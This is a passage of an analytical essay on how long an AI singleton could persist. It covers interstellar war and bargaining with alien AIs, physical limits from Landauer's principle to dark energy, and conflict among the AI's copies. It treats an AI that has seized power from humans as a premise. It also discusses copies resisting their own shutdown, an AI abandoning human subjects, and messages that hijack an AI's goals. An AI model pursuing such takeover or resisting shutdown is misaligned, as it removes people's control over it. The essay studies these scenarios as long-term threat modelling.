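The self-sampling assumption instead treats us as a random sample of the observers who actually exist. It can make future contact look unlikely, unless planets around long-lived stars are habitable and humans are early. Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. He doesn't derive the figure from a model, but it seems sensible to use while the models disagree this much.

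### Attack and defence between stars

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to take or destroy territory compared with holding it. MacAskill suggests that widespread space settlement could plausibly make defence dominant, so that even a fairly weak power could keep its stars indefinitely. He also notes that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until somebody found a way around them. After technological maturity, no new inventions would upset the balance, but it could have settled in favour of either side.

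Distance is the defender's main advantage. An attacker has to carry its weapons across light-years, and it has to slow down on arrival if it wants to occupy the territory. The defender can use the whole energy output of its star, and can also scatter gravel in the attacker's path. If a ship hits a one-gram pebble at 80% of the speed of light, the collision releases about as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

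Distance also limits the advantage of size. Forces 100 million light-years behind the border would need 125 million years to reach it at 80% of the speed of light. An AI with 30 million galaxies might therefore be no stronger at the border than one with 100,000 for a very long time.

An attacker is more likely to succeed if it only aims to destroy. A projectile that never slows down needs less fuel and gives little warning. If it comes from 10 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light, the light from its launch arrives only 37 days before it does, and a planet can't move out of the way. The attacker can also choose where to strike. If 100 star systems each devote a tenth of their output to attacking one, the target faces ten times its own output, and help from its neighbours may be years away.

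Even an attacker that wants territory might need only one foothold. Self-replicating machines like those Armstrong and Sandberg describe could turn an unused planet into an industrial base within decades, so a defender would have to watch every unused planet it owned.

Some attacks could travel at the speed of light and so give no warning. A message might contain a program that takes over the AI's computers, or an argument that changes the AI's goal. The AI could refuse to listen, but that would make it hard to negotiate. Hanson and colleagues also mention that a civilization might trigger vacuum decay, if that is possible. This would be more useful as a threat than as a weapon, because it would destroy the attacker too.

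Holding territory seems easier than capturing it across interstellar distances, and the defender's advantage should be even greater between galaxies. But destroying territory may be easier than protecting it. Two AIs could then each ruin the other's border stars without gaining much, which gives both a reason to leave the other alone. That reason disappears if one of them would be satisfied with only destroying the other's stars.

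### Conquest, borders, trade and merger

| Outcome | Monopoly of power | The original AI | Its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It conquers the other power | Returns | Rules both territories | Applies in both |
| The other power conquers it | Passes to the conqueror | Loses power | Ends, unless the conqueror shares it |
| Stable border | Ends | Rules its own side | Survives on its own side |
| Border with trade | Ends | Rules its own side | Survives, and gains something on the other side |
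| Merger | Returns under a new ruler | Becomes part of the new ruler | Survives as part of a compromise |

War would waste resources that both sides could use. Suppose a war destroys a fifth of everything and the winner takes the rest. Two equally matched AIs would each expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both would prefer to split everything evenly without a war. If one had a 90% chance of winning, it would expect 72% and its opponent 8%. Any peaceful split that gave the stronger AI between 72% and 92% would be better for both, as long as each valued resources in proportion to their amount. They might still fight if each overestimated its own strength, or if neither trusted the other to keep a bargain.

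AI might make bargains easier to trust. MacAskill describes how two countries could agree on a treaty, design all their military and police AIs to obey it, and inspect each other's systems. Two alien AIs would find this harder, because their designs would be unfamiliar to each other and neither could visit the other's territory for millions of years. They would also have no archived common ancestor to settle their disputes, as separated branches of one singleton might. A treaty that only sets a border would require less trust.

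The peace would have to be extremely reliable, however. If each side had a one in a billion chance per year of starting a war, the peace would have an even chance of lasting about 350 million years. An AI with several neighbours would need a lower risk of war with each of them for the same odds.

Trade could give both sides more reason to keep the peace. Designs and discoveries are the easiest goods to send, but two technologically mature AIs might have little to teach each other. They could still advance each other's goals. Suppose one AI wants forests and the other wants to prove theorems. The first could run computers for the second on worlds too cold and dark for trees, and the second could plant forests on warm planets it hardly needed. An AI that wanted only to hold power would gain less from such a trade.

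In a merger, the two AIs would jointly build a successor, check that it pursued an agreed mixture of their goals, and hand over their territory and weapons. The details of the mixture could matter enormously. Let x be the share of resources spent on forests and 1 − x the share spent on theorems. If the successor maximizes the weighted sum

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x),

and the weight w is even slightly above one half, its best choice is x = 1, and the theorem-proving AI gets nothing. If it maximizes the product x(1 − x) instead, each goal gets half. The two AIs could also write fixed shares into the agreement.

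A merger would end the need to guard the border, but it would take a long time to complete. In a domain with a radius of 100 million light-years, the farthest copies would hear about it 100 million years later. They would first have to make sure the announcement was not an enemy's trick, and then accept a new goal they had no part in choosing. A copy that cared only about the original goal should accept if it believed the compromise served that goal better than continued rivalry would.

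A stable border seems the most likely of these outcomes, because it requires the least trust and probably leaves neither side much to gain from invasion. It would also change the least for people living under a hostile AI. Conquest or merger would put them under a new ruler, who could treat them better or worse.

### Acting as if someone stronger exists

The possibility that a stronger civilization exists might affect how an AI behaves long before any contact. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) considers whether there is a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences or agreements set norms for the universe. These beings could include older AI civilizations. Bostrom argues that humans may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect those norms.

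The self-interested reason could also apply to an AI that had already seized power. Suppose it sees a 1% chance of meeting a stronger civilization that lets well-behaved newcomers keep half their resources and takes everything from the others. Behaving well then raises the share of its resources it expects to keep by half a percentage point. If treating its human subjects well uses only 0.1% of those resources, it should do so even if it cares nothing about them. For similar reasons, it might spare weaker civilizations and avoid experiments that could damage the universe for everyone.

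The main problem with this argument is that nobody knows what the host wants. A different host might reward the fastest expansion and regard mercy as wasteful, and the two possibilities could cancel out. The argument works only if some norms are more likely than others. A norm against attacking strangers seems fairly likely, because any power that expects to meet stronger ones would benefit from it. It is much less clear that a host would care how an AI had treated the species that built it. The host would also have to find out what happened millions of years earlier, and the only detailed records might be the AI's own.

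## How long physics would let it run

An AI singleton that never met a rival would still need matter and energy to run. Physics poses almost no obstacle to it ruling for a million years. Whether it could rule for a trillion years depends partly on how the universe expands, and ruling forever may be impossible.

### From volcanoes to the death of the Sun

Ord's estimate of a one in 10,000 natural risk this century is about humans, and much of it would not apply to an AI. For example, Forethought lists pandemics among the largest natural risks, but pathogens can't infect computers. A supervolcano erupts every few tens of thousands of years, so an order that ruled for a million years would probably go through dozens of eruptions. An order with nuclear reactors could run on them until the sky cleared after each eruption.

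An AI could prevent most asteroid impacts. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. If an asteroid is ten years from hitting Earth, changing its velocity by 2 centimetres per second moves it by roughly the Earth's radius before it arrives.

The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years, which will eventually kill plants and animals. Machines don't need oceans or breathable air, so the change might hardly affect an AI until the Sun swelled and engulfed the Earth. By then the AI would have had several billion years to leave. Forethought suggests that a civilization that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle in a few neighbouring solar systems, with communication delays of a few years.

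### After the stars burn out

In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin (1997) worked out what should happen to planets, stars and galaxies over much longer periods. The universe is now about 10¹⁰ years old, and ordinary stars will keep evolving until it is about 10¹⁵ years old. Protons may decay when it is between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ years old, and black holes should evaporate when it is between 10⁶⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰.

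| Limit | Roughly when | How well established | What an AI order could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | Every few tens of thousands of years | Good evidence, uncertain rate | Use nuclear power |
| Asteroid as large as the dinosaurs' | Every 100 million years or so | Good evidence | Deflect it |
| The Sun swallows the Earth | 7–8 billion years | Well-understood physics | Move to other stars |
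| Star formation ends | About 10¹⁴ years | Plausible, if nobody interferes | Store hydrogen beforehand |
| Protons decay | More than 10³⁴ years, if ever | Predicted by some theories, never seen | Nothing known |
| Black holes evaporate | 10⁶⁷ to 10¹⁰⁰ years | Widely accepted theory, never seen | Live off them until they are gone |

An AI could keep running long after stars stop forming if it saved their hydrogen for its own use. Stars radiate nearly all their energy into empty space, but an AI could take one apart and store the hydrogen in lumps too small to ignite. Fusing the Sun's hydrogen could release about 9 × 10⁴⁴ joules, enough to supply humanity's present energy use of about 20 trillion watts for 10²⁴ years. That is ten billion times as long as stars will go on forming, and the AI would have to guard the fuel for all that time.

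Proton decay would be much harder to survive, because replacement parts would decay along with everything else. In 2020, physicists at Super-Kamiokande, an underground water tank in Japan, reported that protons last at least 2.4 × 10³⁴ years on average if they decay in the way the experiment was looking for. This rules out the early part of Adams and Laughlin's range for that kind of decay. At that rate, a one-tonne computer would lose about one proton every 80,000 years. The damage would be easy to repair for a very long time, but eventually there would be no atoms left to repair it with.

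Black holes might then be the last large source of energy. One with the mass of the Sun should take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate, and the largest about 10¹⁰⁰ years. But they would supply an AI with very little power. A black hole with the Sun's mass radiates about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules a year, which at today's cosmic background temperature would be enough to erase only about 100 bits of information.

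### Landauer's limit

A computer needs free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. A hot engine in a cold room has free energy, but once the engine and the room reach the same temperature, the engine stops, even though no energy has disappeared. Likewise, a computer can't run on the heat of its surroundings if it is at the same temperature as they are.

Rolf Landauer showed in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) that erasing information has a minimum cost. Suppose a bit could be 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it was before. The memory now has one possible state instead of two, so it has become more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so something else must become less orderly. If the machine does this by heating its surroundings, the heat is at least

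E = kT ln 2

per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 2.7 kelvin, so the minimum there is now about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

Charles Bennett showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) that a computer can in principle compute without erasing anything, if it does a calculation, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its working memory. But repairing damage does require erasure, because a bit that might be right or wrong before the repair is right afterwards in both cases. The machine could keep a log of every error it fixed, but when the log filled up, it would have to be erased.

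A store of free energy E can therefore pay for at most

N = E/(kT ln 2)

erasures at a fixed temperature. If an AI could turn the Sun's entire mass into useful energy, it could erase about 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits at today's background temperature. That is an enormous number, but it is finite, and so is the number of repairs.

Storing a goal would use very little of this. Finnveden's scheme for preserving a petabyte keeps 25 petabytes in all, and ordinary memory of that size would develop about 3 million errors a day. The machine must find each error to fix it, and recording an error's location takes at least about 37 bits. At the theoretical limit, a trillion years of repairs would take about one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre.

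Real hardware uses far more energy. About 1,250 ordinary disk drives could hold those 25 petabytes, and they would draw roughly 9 kilowatts. Running them for a trillion years would take less energy than the Sun emits in a thousandth of a second. The energy needed for storing a goal would therefore not prevent an order from lasting a trillion years, though thinking, building and fighting would use much more.

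### Dyson's plan for endless life

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that life could think forever on a finite supply of energy if the universe kept getting colder. He assumed that a creature's speed of thought is proportional to its temperature, and its power use to the square of its temperature. If it cools to half its temperature, it thinks half as fast but uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. If each million thoughts takes half as much energy as the million before, an infinite number of thoughts takes only twice as much energy as the first million.

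The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. In Dyson's model, the most heat a creature can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square, so below a certain temperature it would overheat. His solution was for the creature to alternate between thinking and hibernating while its heat escapes, hibernating for a larger share of the time as it gets colder. He estimated that a society as complex as humanity would need only about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

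Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman objected in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that constant dark energy would prevent this. Dark energy is the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If it stays constant, the expansion creates a horizon beyond which nothing can reach us, and theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does. The radiation's temperature is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and nothing can stay colder than that without using energy. Erasing a bit would therefore always take at least 2 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. The energy in the Sun's mass would be enough for about 10¹⁰⁰ erasures at that temperature.

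Krauss and Starkman thought endless life was doubtful even without this lowest temperature. A finite object can hold energy only in discrete amounts, so it can't keep cooling in ever smaller steps. A hibernating creature also needs an alarm clock, and the clock must use some energy to wake it.

Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, reports that Dyson later defended his main argument by replacing digital computers with analogue ones, whose states vary continuously. But Vidal adds, citing Dyson himself, that the scheme does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Analogue computers would also be a poor choice for an AI singleton, because it would have to give up the digital error correction that keeps its goal intact, and its goal might then change even if it could think forever.

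### Waiting for a colder universe

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic (2017) argued from Landauer's limit that if erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, a civilization could save its energy now and compute far more later. They called this waiting aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot weather, and estimated that it could multiply the number of computations by about 10³⁰. They also proposed it as a possible reason why we see no aliens.

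The universe would have to double in size about 100 times to cool that far, which would take about 1.2 trillion years at the eventual rate of one doubling every 12 billion years. An AI that valued computations in strict proportion to their number should be willing to wait even if it were very unlikely to survive the wait, because it would gain on average as long as its annual risk of losing everything were below about 6 in 100 billion. Its own stability would therefore be extremely valuable to it, and it might do almost nothing except guard its resources for most of its rule.

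Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the gain from waiting rests on a mistake. Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed that a computer can dispose of disorder only by heating the cosmic background, but it could also move the disorder into anything that is still orderly. For example, a computer with blank memory can swap a bit it no longer needs for a blank one, without spending energy to erase it. Each swap uses up one blank bit, whether the universe is hot or cold. The universe today contains enormous amounts of matter far from its most disordered state, and Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilization can use this matter in the same way, using up one bit of order for each bit it erases.

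This rebuttal seems right, and it removes the main reason to sleep for a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues concede that in the distant future, the cosmic background may be the only place left to dispose of disorder. Starlight that escapes into space uses up order without computing anything, so an AI might also have good reason to stop its stars from burning, but it could do this while staying awake.

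### Vacuum decay and the Big Rip

An AI could not stop vacuum decay once it began. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could form by chance. The edge of the bubble would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy every atom it reached. Backup copies of the AI would help only if they were in groups of galaxies already permanently out of contact with one another.

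*Scale-Invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2018) estimates the lifetime of our vacuum at about 10¹³⁹ years, with 95% confidence that it is more than 10⁵⁸ years. If so, even a trillion-year singleton could ignore the danger of vacuum decay, leaving aside a decay set off by an experiment. But the estimate depends heavily on the exact mass of the top quark and assumes that no undiscovered particles affect the result. Such particles could make the vacuum perfectly stable or much less stable.

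Observations give a much weaker guarantee. Our own survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be around to notice if one had already happened here. *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, avoids this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed earlier than ours. The paper concludes with 99.9% confidence that natural disasters able to destroy a planet in this way happen less than once per billion years in any one place. Even at that maximum rate, an order would have a 99.9% chance of surviving them for a million years but practically no chance of lasting a trillion, so the case for a trillion years depends on the theoretical calculation.

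The expansion of space could also tear everything apart in a "Big Rip". Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is exactly −1, the density never changes. If w stays below −1, the density grows without limit and causes a Big Rip. In *Phantom Energy*, Caldwell, Kamionkowski and Weinberg (2003) calculated that this would happen in about 22 billion years if w were −1.5. The Milky Way would be torn apart about 60 million years before the end, the solar system about three months before, and the Earth in the last half hour. If w were −1.1, by the same formula, the end would be more than 100 billion years away.

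### Whether dark energy is weakening

Adams and Laughlin wrote their history of the future in 1997, a year before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Recent surveys suggest that the forecast may need another large revision. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping nearly 50 million galaxies. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that an analysis of DESI's first three years of data suggests the expansion is still speeding up, but by less and less.

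Physicists measure the strength of such evidence in sigmas. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a three-sigma result about once in 370 tries and a five-sigma result, the usual standard for a discovery, about once in 1.7 million. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, combined DESI's map with other observations and found evidence of up to 4.2 sigma that dark energy changes. The strength depended on which set of supernovae (exploding stars) they used to measure distances.

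Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, describe how later corrections to these collections changed the result:

| Supernova collection | Evidence with DESI's 2025 data | After later corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8 sigma | 3.2 sigma |
| Union3 | 3.8 sigma | 3.4 sigma |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2 sigma | 3.2 sigma |

The strongest of the three results has weakened and the weakest has strengthened, so they now nearly agree. Camilleri and colleagues merged two of the collections into one of 2,884 supernovae and found a 3.3 sigma preference for changing dark energy. However, they found only a weak preference when they used a Bayesian method, which penalizes theories for extra adjustable numbers.

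The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, allows a partial check. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, found a 2.2 sigma result from its data alone and 3.0 sigma after adding DESI's map and observations of the cosmic background. Without supernovae, the result was 2.6 sigma, so errors in the supernova distances are unlikely to explain the whole result.

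Cosmologists still disagree about DESI's result. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as very convinced by it, while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the team has misinterpreted its data. DESI's full five-year analysis should help, and is expected in 2027, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. For now, the evidence makes forecasts based on constant dark energy less certain, but is too weak to replace them.

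*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) sets out the possible futures if dark energy is changing: it might regain its strength and cause a Big Rip, fade almost to nothing while the universe keeps expanding, or become negative and pull everything back together in a Big Crunch. The current best fits put w above −1 today, at about −0.86 in Camilleri and colleagues' analysis, which counts somewhat against a Big Rip. But their formula for w describes the past. If it still held when the universe had doubled in size, w would be about −0.26, too high for dark energy to drive any acceleration. Nobody has shown that the formula holds that far ahead.

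A Big Crunch could end the universe in about 20 billion years, according to the best fit in *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025). They fitted the survey data with a model in which dark energy combines a very light particle, called an axion, with a negative cosmological constant. In the best fit, the universe grows to 1.69 times its present size over the next 11 billion years, then shrinks. They stress that the observations still need checking, and the 4.2-sigma result they started from has since weakened. Their data also allow a positive constant and endless expansion, though with a poorer fit.

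If Luu and colleagues are right, no singleton could last a trillion years, even if its copies stayed loyal. A few physicists have been more hopeful about what a collapsing universe would allow. Frank Tipler's omega-point theory, which Vidal discusses, describes special kinds of collapse in which the available energy and the number of possible computations are unlimited. The theory is very speculative, and the computers would have to keep working as temperatures rose ever higher.

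If dark energy fades away instead, an AI singleton would have a better chance of lasting forever, because the minimum temperature that made Dyson's scheme fail would disappear. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (Freese and Kinney, 2002) found that life might be able to continue forever if dark energy weakens in certain ways. The same observations could therefore mean that a singleton has at most 20 billion years left or that it has no physical time limit, but they make almost no difference to whether it could last a million years.

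### Whether scarcity would divide the order

Running out of energy could also end a singleton indirectly, if its parts fought over what remained. If its energy use stayed level, this need not happen until long after the stars burn out. But a singleton that started with humanity's present energy use and increased it by 1% a year would need the entire output of the Milky Way in about 5,500 years. It would run short well before then, because it could not reach most of the galaxy in time. A singleton could prevent this by limiting how many AI copies run, if it can still enforce the limit.

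Suppose two regions share a store of fuel, and each would like to save half its share for the distant future. If either suspects that the other will take more than agreed, it has a reason to use the fuel first. The singleton could divide the store in advance, but then each region would have to guard its part. Theft would take very little energy compared with what it could gain. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ joules, while the hydrogen of a star like the Sun holds more than a billion billion billion times as much.

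Copies with an impersonal goal would have less reason to steal fuel, and might agree to shut most of themselves down and leave the fuel to a few. If the copies cared somewhat about themselves, they might accept such a plan while fuel was plentiful but resist it when it was their turn to shut down.

Loyal copies could still disagree about how fast to use the fuel. If the goal is to protect good lives, one region might want to support a trillion people for a million years, and another a million people for a trillion years. Both plans provide the same total years of life and might need similar amounts of energy, but the regions can't follow both with one store of fuel. It would be easiest to get a ruling early, while there was still enough fuel for each region to try its own plan.

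While stars still shone, an AI would probably have little reason to get rid of humans to save resources. Feeding ten billion people takes about a trillion watts of food energy, and growing that food might take a hundred times as much sunlight, which is about one part in 4 trillion of the Sun's output. If the AI later ran on stored fuel, humans would use a noticeable share of it, since growing their food would take several times as much power as all of humanity's machines use today. An AI whose only goal was to last as long as possible might then stop supporting them.

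The last stage could be the most dangerous for an order held together by mutual benefit. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players often cooperate because betrayal now would hurt them later. If everyone knows which round is the last, that reason is gone in that round. Selfish players who expect betrayal in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning works back to the start. Parts of a singleton that could calculate when the fuel would run out might reason this way long before it did. They would be less likely to if the date were uncertain, or if they cared more about the goal than about their own fate.
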